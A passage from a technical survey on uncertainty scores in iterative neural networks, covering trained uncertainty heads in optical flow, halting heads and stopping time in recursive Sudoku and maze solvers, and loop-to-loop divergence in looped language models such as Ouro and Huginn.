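To train the head, Sun and colleagues first let the network estimate the flow between two frames. They then alter the frames, for example by rotating, rescaling or shifting them, adding noise or erasing patches. They apply the same geometric changes to the estimated flow and run the network again on the altered frames. The two flows should agree wherever the network is reliable. If $D$ is the sum of their horizontal and vertical differences at a pixel, the head's loss there is

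$$\ell = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,D}{\sigma} + \log \sigma$$

The first term penalises a small $\sigma$ where the flows disagree, and the second discourages a large $\sigma$ everywhere. With a disagreement of 2 pixels, the loss is 2.83 for $\sigma = 1$ and 2.59 for $\sigma = 10$. The minimum is 2.04, at $\sigma = 2.83$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the disagreement. Sun and colleagues derive the loss from a Laplace distribution with independent horizontal and vertical errors. This would normally give two $\log \sigma$ terms, but the loss has only one, which doubles the best $\sigma$. The doubling does not affect the ranking of pixels, but $\sigma$ should be rescaled before it is read as an error in pixels.

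The head's loss does not influence the flow estimates. When Sun and colleagues let it do so, the share of clearly wrong pixels on KITTI 2015, a set of driving scenes, rose from 6.9% to 7.7%. Without any head, the share was 6.8%. Feeding the uncertainty back into the correction lowered the share slightly, from 6.69% to 6.59%. Adding the same layers without the uncertainty raised it to 6.81%, so the gain did not come from the larger network.

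The uncertainty was more useful for deciding when to replace an estimate. If the flow to the next frame is uncertain at a pixel but the flow to the previous frame is not, a small extra network replaces the uncertain flow with a prediction based on the other. Among pixels hidden in the next frame, this lowered the share with wrong flow from 16.0% to 14.2%. Replacing the flow at all pixels that an ordinary visibility check marks as hidden raised the share to 27.7%, because many of the original estimates there were good.

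Sun and colleagues also measured how well the uncertainty ranks errors. They removed pixels from most to least uncertain, tracked the average error of the rest, and compared this curve with the one obtained by removing the largest errors first. The area between the curves is zero for a perfect ranking. The table also gives the rank correlation between uncertainty and error:

| Score | Area, Sintel | Rank correlation, Sintel | Area, KITTI | Rank correlation, KITTI |
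|---|---|---|---|---|
| U2Flow's head | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Disagreement between forward and backward flow | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| PDC-Net+, trained with known motion | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Smoothness of the flow | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

The head ranks errors best on both datasets, although its training data included the Sintel images (scenes from an animated film). The KITTI columns combine the 2012 and 2015 collections. A separate experiment on KITTI 2015 alone gave an area of 0.22 and a correlation of 0.48. If the combined figures are plain averages, the area for the 2012 collection would have to be about 0.02. That seems implausibly good, so the two experiments may have computed the measure differently.

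In that separate experiment, going from 2 to 12 passes cut the average flow error on Sintel from 3.52 to 2.32 pixels, but the area stayed at 0.11. On KITTI 2015, the flow error halved while the rank correlation fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.48. Sun and colleagues infer that the head relies more on features of the images than on the final flow. A program could therefore run two passes, which take 18 milliseconds instead of 66, and use the head to decide which images need the remaining passes.

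The head learns only about errors that the alterations provoke. When Sun and colleagues trained it with changes in appearance alone, such as colour and noise, the area on Sintel rose to 0.46. With geometric changes alone, it was 0.12. They caution that their alterations may not cover severe motion blur or atmospheric distortion. If the network repeats a mistake on the altered frames, the disagreement is close to zero, so the loss trains the head to be confident in that mistake. Convergence scores have a similar weakness when a wrong answer is stable.

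### Confidence trained on known errors

*FlowIt* (Safadoust, Tosi and colleagues, 2026) uses training scenes with known motion, so the network can learn confidence from its actual errors. For each location in the first frame, the network begins by estimating the probability of a match with each location in the second. The initial confidence $\Gamma^0$ is the total probability in a 5×5 window of locations around the best match. It is high when one small area matches much better than the rest, and low when several distant places look alike.

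Three refinement passes follow. Each corrects the flow, the confidence map and a map of which pixels remain visible. To keep confidence between 0 and 1, the network adds its correction on a logarithmic-odds scale:

$$\Gamma^{t+1} = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\frac{\Gamma^t}{1-\Gamma^t} + \Delta\Gamma^t\right)$$

A confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.88 after a correction of 2, and 0.98 after another correction of 2.

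The training target for the confidence is 1 where the flow error is below 4 pixels and 0 elsewhere, and the loss is the absolute difference between the confidence and the target. This loss makes the confidence hard to interpret as a probability, because it pushes the confidence towards 0 or 1. For example, if 60% of pixels of a certain kind have errors below 4 pixels, the average loss for a confidence $\gamma$ is $0.6(1-\gamma) + 0.4\gamma$, which is lowest at $\gamma = 1$. A squared or logarithmic loss would be lowest at $\gamma = 0.6$.

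On FlyingChairs, a synthetic dataset, the average flow error was 0.708 pixels when refinement used neither the visibility map nor the confidence map. It was 0.638 with the visibility map and 0.617 with both, so confidence accounts for the smaller part of the gain. Safadoust and colleagues measure only flow accuracy, and a confidence map that helps refinement may still be poor at flagging unreliable estimates.

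Earlier work on stereo matching connects trained heads to convergence scores. Stereo networks estimate disparity, the horizontal shift of each pixel between the views of two cameras. Xiao and Zhao (2024), in *Rectified Iterative Disparity for Stereo Matching*, train a head on a smooth function of the error:

$$U = \text{sigmoid}(1.5\,|d_{\text{true}} - d_k| - 3)$$

The target is 0.05 for a perfect disparity, 0.5 for an error of 2 pixels and 0.95 for an error of 4. The head and the update estimate closely related quantities, because the ideal next update is $d_{\text{true}} - d_k$. An ideal network's next update would therefore equal the error.

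Real updates fall well short of this ideal. Xiao and Zhao ran an existing stereo network on indoor scenes unlike its training data and recorded its updates and errors across passes. 97.9% of updates were at most 1 pixel, but only 83.8% of errors were that small, so at least 14% of cases combined a small update with a larger error. A score based on a single update can therefore miss many errors, although some of these may have been corrected by the final pass, since several small updates can add up to a large correction.

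### Rewarding each gain in a classifier's prediction

Kallel, Tölle and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce*, train a classifier to improve its class probabilities over several passes. Their method, Reinforced Iterative Classification, starts by giving every class the same probability. On each training pass, the network draws a new set of probabilities from a distribution that it has learned, and receives a reward for any gain in the log-probability of the correct label $y$:

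$$r_t = \log a_{t,y} - \log a_{t-1,y}$$

With ten classes, the correct class starts with a probability of 0.1. If three passes change this to 0.5, 0.8 and then 0.6, the rewards are 1.61, 0.47 and −0.29. They add up to $\log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79$, so the undiscounted total depends only on the first and last predictions. Training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.8 per pass, which also encourages useful early predictions.

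A second head, the critic, predicts the discounted reward still to come. Kallel and colleagues prove that its ideal value is

$$V(s_t) = L_t - \mathbb{E}[L_{t+N}]$$

Here $L_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the current prediction, and $N$ is a random number of further passes, five on average. A positive value means continuing should bring the prediction closer to the truth. In use, the network stops once the critic's value is zero or below, or after 20 passes.

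The critic's value does not measure confidence. Its ideal value is zero for an ambiguous photograph whose predicted probabilities are already right, even though the most probable label will often be wrong. It can also be zero for a clear photograph that the network has misclassified and cannot correct. An alarm should therefore use the class probabilities, with the critic's value as extra information about whether to continue.

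Kallel and colleagues tested the method on ten image datasets, with five training runs on each. At prediction time the network can use the mean of its learned distribution on each pass, or draw samples and average ten complete runs. Some of the results, as accuracy followed by expected calibration error, were:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Mean prediction | Sampled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
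| CIFAR-10 | 88.6%, 0.049 | 92.6%, 0.030 | 89.0%, 0.030 |
| CIFAR-10 with 9% wrong labels | 85.7%, 0.011 | 88.0%, 0.081 | 85.4%, 0.050 |
| CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels | 75.4%, 0.176 | 73.6%, 0.284 | 64.1%, 0.051 |
| ImageWoof (dog breeds) | 82.1%, 0.085 | 85.3%, 0.038 | 82.8%, 0.017 |
| Scans of organs | 80.0%, 0.125 | 81.2%, 0.050 | 81.0%, 0.054 |

The mean prediction was more accurate than the ordinary classifier on seven of the ten datasets but better calibrated on only five. The sampled prediction was better calibrated on nine but sometimes much less accurate. Two older methods that learn when to stop, ACT and PonderNet, had calibration errors of 0.079 and 0.087 on ImageWoof, about the same as the ordinary classifier, so making several passes does not by itself improve calibration.

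The improvement also depends on when training stops. For the results above, Kallel and colleagues chose the version of each network with the lowest loss on separate validation images. When they instead chose the version with the highest validation accuracy, the mean prediction's calibration error on tissue images rose from 0.069 to 0.404, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Training takes about ten times as long as for an ordinary classifier.

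The number of passes would be a misleading uncertainty score here if more passes were taken to mean more doubt. On ImageWoof, the network ran more passes on images that it eventually classified correctly and stopped early on many that it got wrong, because the critic predicted no further gain. The critic also makes mistakes. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels or 9% wrong ones, its choice to stop or continue was right in 69% to 87% of the states tested. With 40% wrong labels, the critic for the mean prediction identified only 44% of the cases in which continuing would have helped.

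### Uncertainty over time and human reaction times

An uncertainty head produces a curve over the passes, and the whole curve may be more informative than its last point. In earlier work, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, used the area under this curve as a reaction time:

$$\xi = \int_0^T \epsilon(t)\,dt$$

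For example, the uncertainties 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to 1.8, while 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 add up to 2.8. Both end at 0.1, but the second network's uncertainty stayed high for longer.

The uncertainty $\epsilon$ comes from evidential deep learning, in which a classifier outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. Strong evidence for one class makes the distribution narrow and $\epsilon$ low. Goetschalckx and colleagues applied the training loss only to the final state, after 40 steps in most tasks, and added a penalty that makes the hidden state settle. They used no human reaction times in training.

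They compared the area with human data on three tasks. In the first, people and the network decided whether two dots lay on the same outlined object. Both took longer when the dots were further apart or a narrow part of the object separated them, and their times had a correlation of 0.31 for dots on the same object. The correlation was also 0.31 in the second task, predicting which of two baskets a ball would land in after bouncing off planks. It was 0.19 in the third, deciding whether a scene was natural or man-made. With these correlations, the network's times account for only about 10% of the variation in human times from one image to another in the first two tasks, and about 4% in the third.

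On mazes, the area increased with the length of the path between two marked points (correlation 0.84), although the network answered 99% of the mazes correctly. The area on this task therefore reflects how much computation the network needed to reach answers it usually got right. Goetschalckx and colleagues found that the number of junctions, which is known to slow people down, had no effect on the area, and they suggest that the network may explore several paths at once.

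Uncertainty stayed high until the last step for some ambiguous images, such as those with partly hidden objects, even though training pushes the hidden state to settle. A score based on changes in the hidden state could therefore treat these images as resolved. The experiments measure agreement with people and with task difficulty, so it is unclear how well the area under the uncertainty curve would rank the network's own errors.

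### Entropy of averaged stages

A network that outputs probabilities at every stage can provide an uncertainty score without a separate head, by combining how indecisive the probabilities are with how much they change between stages. He, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Reversible Unfolding Network for Concealed Visual Perception with Generative Refinement*, use such a score to find camouflaged animals and other objects that blend into their surroundings. They use an unfolding network, in which each stage imitates one step of an optimisation algorithm. Each of its three stages produces a mask that gives every pixel a probability of belonging to the object.

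The score averages a pixel's probabilities over the stages so far and takes the entropy of the average $p$:

$$E(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Three invented pixels show how it works over two stages:

| Pixel | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Average | Entropy (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

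The variance score is zero for the undecided pixel because its probability never changes. The entropy of the average is high for that pixel, but it is just as high for the pixel that reversed. A user can separate the two by subtracting the average entropy of the individual stages from this value, as with the members of an ensemble. This leaves 0.53 bits for the reversed pixel and zero for the undecided one. If both stages give a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, the entropy of the average is only 0.08 bits, so confident mistakes that stay the same across stages still go unflagged.

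He et al. average this map with a second one, which measures how much the part of the network that extracts the object disagrees with the part that reconstructs the background within a stage. The combined map determines which parts of the mask are redrawn by a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise step by step.

He and colleagues also tried replacing the entropy map with a separate network trained to estimate uncertainty. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the final masks scored 0.758 with the entropy map, 0.750 with the trained network and 0.737 with no map. When the same refiner was applied to another method's masks, the scores were 0.716 with entropy and 0.713 with the trained network. These differences are small, and they do not report how much the scores vary between training runs. The trained network added computation without producing better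 masks than the entropy map, but the experiment does not establish which map detects errors better.

### Choosing between a trained head and a convergence score

A trained head can use information that is not in the successive outputs. Among heads with the same number of parameters, Xiao and Zhao found that using the stored similarities between the two views as input, instead of the image and disparity, lowered the error of the uncertainty estimate from 0.061 to 0.044. A poor match between the views is a reason for doubt even if the disparity has stopped changing. In principle, a head could also learn that certain kinds of stable answers are often wrong, such as the depth of a reflection in a window.

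How well an uncertainty head works depends on the errors available for training. A network that fits its training data closely makes few large errors there, so the head has few examples of the most important failures to learn from. Training the head on separate data would help, but this requires more labels. The head may also fail along with the rest of the network on very unfamiliar inputs. If its output drifts towards a constant, as ordinary predictions often do, it will report a typical level of uncertainty for an image that the network cannot interpret.

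U2Flow provides some indirect evidence that an uncertainty head can remain useful on new data. After training on KITTI's driving scenes, the network had an average error of 5.80 pixels on the harder version of the animated Sintel scenes. Using its uncertainty to decide which estimates to replace reduced the error to 5.49 pixels. The head therefore still identified some of the bad estimates, but Sun and colleagues do not report how well it ranked errors on Sintel.

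A convergence score needs no error labels or extra head, so an engineer can add it to an existing iterative network whose intermediate outputs are usable answers. Applications that already compute uncertainty with a trained head could record both measures. A pixel that changed a lot in recent steps but has low predicted uncertainty is worth checking, as is one that has converged but has high predicted uncertainty.

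No published study appears to compare the variance score with the output of a trained head on the same iterative network. U2Flow would be convenient for this comparison because it already produces 12 flow fields and 12 uncertainty maps for every pair of frames. Computing the variance of the flow fields and ranking the same pixels by both scores would require no further training.

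## Stopping time as a sign of confidence in recursive puzzle solvers

A recursive puzzle solver can stop once its halting head estimates a high enough probability that the current answer is correct. A late stop then suggests low confidence, as slow convergence does. Most of the evidence comes from the Tiny Recursive Model, which *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced as a simpler successor to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

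### The Tiny Recursive Model and its halting head

The model applies one two-layer network $f$ throughout. For each puzzle it keeps the embedded puzzle $x$, an answer state $y$ and a latent state $z$. An output layer can turn $y$ into a completed grid at any time, whereas $z$ holds intermediate work that does not correspond to a grid. One step goes as follows:

1. Update the latent state six times with $z \leftarrow f(x + y + z)$.
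2. Update the answer state once with $y \leftarrow f(y + z)$.
3. Repeat both twice more, which makes 18 updates of $z$ and three of $y$.
4. Decode $y$ into a grid, and compute the halting value $q$ from $y$ with a single linear layer.

A normal run has 16 steps, or 336 applications of the network. Training adds two losses after every step. One is the usual cross-entropy between the predicted digits and the correct ones. The other trains the halting head:

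$$\ell_{\text{halt}} = -c\,\log s(q) - (1-c)\log\big(1 - s(q)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the sigmoid function, which turns $q$ into a confidence between 0 and 1, and $c$ is 1 if every cell of the grid is correct and 0 otherwise. With $q = 2$, the confidence is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13 for a correct grid and 2.13 for a wrong one. Unlike FlowIt's loss, this loss is lowest on average when the confidence equals the true probability of a correct grid.

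The head accepts an answer when $q$ is above zero, which corresponds to a confidence above 0.5. During training, once an answer is accepted, a new puzzle replaces the current one. At prediction time, the standard procedure runs all 16 steps regardless of the head's output.

The design does not assume that the states converge. Training of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model traces the error back through only the last two of six updates. This shortcut is justified at a fixed point, but Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the states are still changing when training uses it. Tracing the error through a full cycle of seven updates instead raised the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 56.5% to 87.4%. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) merged the two states into one whose channels change at different speeds. Their version reads both the answer and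 the halting value from the slow channels and was 3.8 points more accurate on the same puzzles, so a halting head does not require two states.

### Taking the first run to stop

Dillon (2026), in *Speed is Confidence*, trained three copies of the model from different random starts and gave each copy four rotations of every Sudoku. This makes 12 runs per puzzle, whose answers can be combined in several ways:

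| Method | Accuracy | Total steps per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 85.0% | 16 |
| Average of three models | 88.5% | 48 |
| Average of all 12 runs | 91.5% | 192 |
| First of the 12 runs to halt | 97.2% | 18.5 |

Averaging the predicted probabilities lets unfinished runs outweigh a finished one. Suppose the correct digit in a cell is 7. One run has solved the puzzle and gives 7 a probability of 0.99, while two stuck runs each give 4 a probability of 0.7 and 7 a probability of 0.1. The averages are 0.47 for 4 and 0.40 for 7, so averaging selects the wrong digit. One such error makes the whole solution wrong. Using the answer from the first run to halt ignores the stuck runs, and it saves computation because at least one of the 12 runs stopped after a single step on 86.3% of the puzzles.

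Speed may not fully explain the gain. A run can halt only if its answer passes the head's trained check, so the first run to halt has also passed that check. Dillon compares this rule with averaging, but not with letting every run finish and taking the one with the highest halting value. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the timing adds to the halting value.

Stopping time also separated easy puzzles from doubtful ones. When any of the 12 runs halted at the first step, the chosen answer was right 99.2% of the time. When the first halt took eight or more steps, accuracy was 78%. By a rough estimate from these figures and the overall accuracy, flagging every puzzle on which no run halted at the first step would select 13.7% of the puzzles and catch about three quarters of the wrong answers. However, about 85% of the flagged answers would be right.

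Choosing among runs is an easier test of stopping time than flagging unreliable answers. All 12 runs work on the same puzzle, so the rule can work if correct runs tend to stop before wrong ones. Flagging requires comparing stopping times across puzzles, and these can differ even when every answer is right.

Dillon's experiments also cover only one task, with test puzzles from the same collection as the training puzzles and no unfamiliar or manipulated inputs. On an unfamiliar puzzle, the halting head might never halt, or it might halt immediately on a wrong answer. One simple test would be to change a clue so that the Sudoku has no solution, in which case any halt would be false.

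A stopping-time threshold would also need resetting after further training. Between training steps 2,500 and 6,500, the average halting step in Dillon's model fell from 12.3 to 4.4, while accuracy rose from 30.8% to 84.7%. The earlier halting therefore mostly reflects a better solver, but a threshold of ten steps would have been below the average at the start of this period and above it at the end.

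Many of the single model's failures depended on how the puzzle was presented. Dillon relabelled the digits of failed puzzles in eight ways, and the model solved 89% of them in at least one version. That share is approximate because Dillon counted 2,037 failures, but an accuracy of 85.5% on 38,400 test puzzles implies about 5,600.

To get the benefit of several attempts from one run, Dillon trained a model with four latent states in parallel and updated the weights using only the state with the lowest loss. A single run of this model solved 96.9% of the puzzles, nearly as many as the first of 12 ordinary runs to stop.

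When Dillon trained the model directly to settle, by penalising changes in the answer state from one update to the next, accuracy fell to about 65%. Penalising similarity between consecutive states also lowered accuracy, by about 20 points. The first result does not hold for every stability term, since Es'kin and Smorkalov's network did well on the same puzzles with a different one in its loss.

### Choosing among noisy runs with the halting head

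*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) tested the halting head's output as a sign of confidence without using stopping time. The experiment ran a trained model many times on the same puzzle, adding random noise to the latent state before each step. All runs had the same number of steps, and the final answer came from the run with the highest final halting value.

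The halting value can identify a correct answer that few runs reach. On one puzzle that the ordinary model failed, 92 of 100 noisy runs stayed near the same wrong answer and eight reached the correct one, so a majority vote would probably fail. Across 100 validation puzzles, the average halting value at the end of a run was about +6 for correct answers and −6 for wrong ones, which correspond to confidences of 0.998 and 0.002.

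The main results, as percentages of puzzles solved, were:

| Task | Ordinary run | Majority vote | Highest halting value | Any run correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 87.3 | not given | 98.75 | 99.1 |
| Pencil Puzzle Bench, five kinds of logic puzzle | 62.6 | not given | 91.2 | not given |
| Queens on a 16×16 board | 48.1 | 43.1 | 75.5 | not given |
| Maze-Hard | 83.8 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 95.7 |

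In the queens puzzle, queens must be placed so that none attacks another, and most boards in the test have several solutions. Correct runs therefore split their votes among different solutions, while wrong runs often agree. The halting head scores each run separately, so its scores don't depend on whether the runs agree. Selecting among 20 noisy runs solved 75.5% of the boards, while a single noiseless run with the same total number of steps solved 68.8%.

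On mazes, the halting value was a poor guide to which run was correct. At least one run matched the reference path on 95.7% of the mazes, but selecting by halting value gained only 0.7 percentage points over an ordinary run. Part of the problem is that the labels give one shortest path even when several exist, so training penalises the head for marking some valid answers as correct. When Sghaier and colleagues counted any shortest path as correct, selecting by halting value still did worse than a majority vote (91.3% against 93.2%).

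Strong noise also made the head less reliable on Sudoku. With 25 runs per puzzle and moderate noise, choosing the run with the highest halting value gave the correct answer on 98.5% of puzzles. With strong noise, this fell to 80.0%. At least one run was still correct on nearly every puzzle, so the head must have rated a wrong answer above a correct one on almost a fifth of them. A majority vote stayed within four percentage points of its best result, 98.5%.

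A likely cause is that strong noise takes the model into states that training never produced. An unfamiliar or manipulated puzzle might do the same, though adding noise to the latent state differs from changing the input. Taking the highest of 25 values makes the problem worse, because a single inflated score is enough for a wrong answer to be chosen.

### The halting head as an error alarm

Illouz (2026), in *Resample the Answer*, used the head on single noiseless runs, which is closer to how an alarm would work. The model solved 859 of 1,000 Sudokus, and the head rejected 140 of the 141 failures and none of the correct answers. On 308 logic puzzles from Pencil Puzzle Bench, it rejected 84 of the 96 failures and no correct answers.

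These counts set a lower limit on the AUROC. Every rejected failure has a lower halting value than every correct answer. The rejected failures make up 140 of the 141 Sudoku failures, so the AUROC for Sudoku is at least 140/141, or 0.993. For the logic puzzles it is at least 84/96, or 0.875. There were no false alarms among the 859 correct Sudokus, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.35%. These results are strong evidence that a halting head can rank errors below correct answers on familiar puzzles, though Illouz did not test it on mazes.

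The alarm is useful because it shows which puzzles need more computation. Illouz restarts only the rejected puzzles, each time with random vectors in the answer state at the cells the model has to fill. Up to 64 restarts raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 85.9% to 99.4% with about twice the computation of a single run. These restarts recovered 96% of the failures, compared with 85% when the latent state $z$ was randomised instead. Illouz's explanation is that the model soon recomputes $z$ from the puzzle and the answer state, so changes to $z$ alone tend to fade.

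Acceptance is weaker evidence that an answer is correct after many attempts. Retrying raised accuracy on the logic puzzles from 68.8% to 85.6%, which corresponds to solving about 52 of the 84 rejected puzzles. But by the last retry the head had accepted an answer for about 67 of them, so at least 22% of the answers accepted during retries must have been wrong, compared with 5% of those accepted on the first run. The retried puzzles are harder for the model, and each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to cross the threshold. A system that retries should probably raise the threshold or trust late acceptances less.

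Illouz also repeated the noisy-run method on separately trained models. On Sudoku-Extreme, accuracy reached 98.6%, close to the original result. On the validation set of logic puzzles, the method raised accuracy from 68.8% to about 80%. Sghaier and colleagues started with a more accurate model and reported a rise from 81.2% to 94.6%.

### When the computation has finished

A model that gives a wrong answer after 16 steps may need more steps. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two trained Tiny Recursive Models for 512 steps on 1,000 hard Sudokus. One model, which uses attention to pass information between cells, had solved 59.2% of the puzzles by step 16 and 87.5% by step 512. The other, which uses simpler layers, went from 74.4% to 91.9%. Each model later solved more than two thirds of the puzzles it had not solved by step 16, which agrees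 with Shi and colleagues' longer runs.

The size of the changes in the latent state showed whether the model had solved a puzzle, but not whether it soon would. At step 16 of the attention model, the median change was 2.5% of the state's size on solved puzzles and 76% on puzzles that the model solved later. The changes were about as large on puzzles it never solved. A convergence score at step 16 would therefore flag both kinds of unsolved puzzle, which is appropriate because both answers are wrong at that point, but it could not be used to identify which puzzles are worth continuing.

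Krishna and colleagues then lined up the runs by the step at which each first reached the solution. The answer state usually made its largest change so far on that step, where the median change rose from 24% to 88% of the state's size. The changes then fell by more than a factor of ten. A large final change can therefore mean that the model has just reached the solution, and a score computed at that step would raise a false alarm. Running one or two more steps would avoid this. Solutions rarely disappeared afterwards. The attention model temporarily lost 16 of its 875 solutions, and the other model lost none.

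They also measured how much each change shrinks or grows on the next step, which approximates the ratio of successive changes. At step 512, the changes were shrinking on 96% of the puzzles solved early, 92% of those solved late and 30% of those never solved. However, at every state they examined, even after the model had found the solution, some small disturbance would have grown on the next step, so shrinking changes do not mean that a state is stable in every direction.

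A threshold on these changes does not carry over between tasks. On 1,000 hard mazes, 21 runs ended on an invalid path, with a median change of 0.19% at step 16. That is far above the median of about 0.0001% for runs that matched the reference path, but less than a tenth of the value for solved Sudokus. With a threshold set on Sudokus, at least half of the runs with invalid paths would count as settled.

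In other models, the state can keep changing long after the answer is fixed. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied this in the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, which stops when its state stops changing. Near a solution, the state jumps back and forth between two sides of the fixed point, and the jumps shrink slowly. If they shrink by 1% per step, they take about 460 steps to become a hundred times smaller, compared with 44 steps if they shrink by 10%. Removing this back-and-forth component once near the solution made the state settle sooner and left the decoded answer unchanged.

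When Park and Rusch damped the motion before the answer had stabilised, accuracy fell by 5.9 points, although this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.6 to 13.1). Some of the motion is part of the computation, which fits Dillon's result with the penalty on change.

Park and Rusch therefore built a new model, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner, in which one kind of motion cannot affect the answer. It represents each cell's state as a list of complex numbers, and rotating all the numbers in a cell by the same angle leaves the decoded answer unchanged. The halting rule ignores such rotations:

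$$r(z) = \min_{g} \frac{\|T(z) - g\,z\|}{\|z\| + \varepsilon}$$

Here $T(z)$ is the next state, $g$ is any choice of one rotation per cell, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If a cell's only number moves from 1 to $i$, the ordinary change is 1.41. A 90-degree rotation accounts for all of this change, so $r$ is zero. The model halts when $r$ falls below a threshold set for each task.

They compared the two models by how often each halted within a limit of 35,000 steps for Sudokus and 3,000 for mazes with a single solution:

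| Task | Model | Coverage (runs that halted) | Median halting step | Accuracy of halted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | Fixed-Point Reasoning Model | 100.0% | 122 | 91.1% |
| Sudoku-Extreme | Quotient Recurrent Reasoner | 98.0% | 27 | 99.9% |
| Mazes | Fixed-Point Reasoning Model | 96.4% | 36 | 98.2% |
| Mazes | Quotient Recurrent Reasoner | 98.0% | 42 | 98.5% |

On Sudoku, flagging runs that fail to settle would catch none of the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model's errors, because every run settled, including the 8.9% with wrong answers. This model also reduces its own step size to damp oscillations, which may partly explain why its runs settle. With the new model, the same method would flag 2% of the puzzles, almost all of them answered wrongly, and catch about 95% of the errors. However, it would require waiting up to 35,000 steps, and a lower limit would also flag correct runs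 that are slow to halt.

On mazes the two models were nearly equal, and the new one halted slightly later. The Sudoku comparison changes both the network and the halting rule. In one variant, Park and Rusch allowed only a single rotation shared by all cells. That variant still solved 91.3% of the Sudokus but never halted, so the rule works only if the network's leftover motion is the kind the rule ignores.

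### Hard puzzles and unreliable answers

Stopping time partly measures how much work a puzzle needs. Park and Rusch compared stopping time with the number of blank cells in 42,023 Sudokus and found rank correlations of 0.36 for the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner and 0.20 for the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model. The correlations were almost the same when they measured difficulty by how often a conventional solver backtracked. Based on the squared correlations, difficulty accounts for about 13% and 4% of the variation in the order of stopping times.

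Other studies differ on how strong this link is. Dillon reports correlations with solver effort of 0.61 for the ordinary Tiny Recursive Model and 0.73 for the version with four latent states. Krishna and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.10 between a puzzle's difficulty rating and the step at which the model first solved it, so the model tended to solve harder puzzles slightly sooner. Their puzzles all came from a list of exceptionally hard Sudokus, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to weaken correlations. They also left out puzzles that the model never solved, whereas measurements of halting time can include failed runs that reach the step limit.

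Many slow answers are correct. The Quotient Recurrent Reasoner needed more than 865 steps on about one Sudoku in twenty, yet only 0.1% of its halted runs were wrong. Even if all the wrong runs were slow, about 97% of the slow runs that halted were right. Flagging slow runs would mostly pick out puzzles that need more computation.

The puzzles the network fails to solve are also not always the hard ones. In Krishna and colleagues' attention model, the puzzles still unsolved after 512 steps had a median rating of 20 backtracks, compared with 27 for those solved within 16 steps. The rating reflects a Sudoku's difficulty for a conventional solver, which may differ from its difficulty for the network.

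One way to separate difficulty from unreliability is to compare each stopping time with the usual time for correct answers on similar puzzles. If Sudokus with 58 blanks normally take 30 steps, a run of 300 steps is suspicious, but it may be ordinary for puzzles that usually take 250. Puzzles can be grouped by their number of blanks, which is known before the network starts. Grouping them by number of backtracks would be a poor choice in practice, because counting backtracks requires solving each puzzle by another method.

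This adjustment would not catch a wrong answer that arrives quickly. In Dillon's experiment, 0.8% of the answers from runs that halted at the first step were wrong, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model sometimes settles at a false fixed point. For Sudoku, checking the grid against the rules and the original clues exposes every such error. On tasks without a rule check, the halting value may still be low when the stopping time looks normal, if training included similar mistakes.

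## Reading uncertainty from looped language models

A puzzle solver produces one answer per run, and its halting head is trained to evaluate that whole answer. A looped language model instead repeats its loop for each token it generates. It may revise its prediction heavily for one token and not at all for the next, and a token whose prediction has settled can still be part of a wrong answer. The loops therefore provide signals about single tokens, which a user has to combine to judge the whole answer.

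### How Ouro and Huginn work

Ouro comes in two main sizes, with 24 layers (1.4 billion parameters) and 48 layers (2.6 billion). Both run each token through the whole stack four times, feeding the last layer's output back into the first. In the larger model, each token therefore goes through 192 layer computations. During training, the output layer converts the hidden state at the end of every loop into next-token probabilities, and the loss covers all four predictions.

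In Huginn, two layers first turn the text into an internal representation, a core of four layers then runs repeatedly, and two final layers prepare the output. On each pass, the core receives its own previous state and the original representation of the text, which is called input injection. The user can choose the number of passes. With 16 passes, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layer applications.

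Ouro offers three signals: the change in the next-token distribution from loop to loop, a learned exit gate, and the hidden states. Huginn has no exit gate but offers the other two.

The choice of where to read the distribution makes a large difference. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) decoded Ouro's states at the ends of loops 1, 2 and 3 and reported divergences, apparently from the final output, of 1.7, 0.5 and 0.1 nats. One layer before the end of the last loop, the divergence was 0.8 nats, higher than at the end of loop 2. Training made Ouro's states readable at the ends of loops, so an uncertainty score should use only those points.

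### Divergence between loops

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, introduced earlier as a convergence score, applies directly to next-token probabilities. Let $D_t$ be the divergence of the distribution after loop $t$ from the one after loop $t-1$. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "yes" and "no", and the probability of "yes" rises from 0.5 after the first loop to 0.8 after the second. Then

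$$D_2 = 0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193 \text{ nats}$$

Three invented tokens show what the measure detects over four loops:

| Token | Probability of "yes" | Divergence at loops 2, 3 and 4 | Final entropy |
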